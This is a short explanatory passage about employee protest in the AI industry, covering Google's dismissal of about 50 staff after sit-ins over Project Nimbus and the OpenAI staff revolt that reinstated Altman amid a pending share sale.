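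Protesting has become riskier for Google's employees. Six years after the Maven petition, some held sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract. Employees also do not always favor caution. The industry's most successful staff revolt returned Altman to OpenAI, and many of the employees who signed on to it were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.
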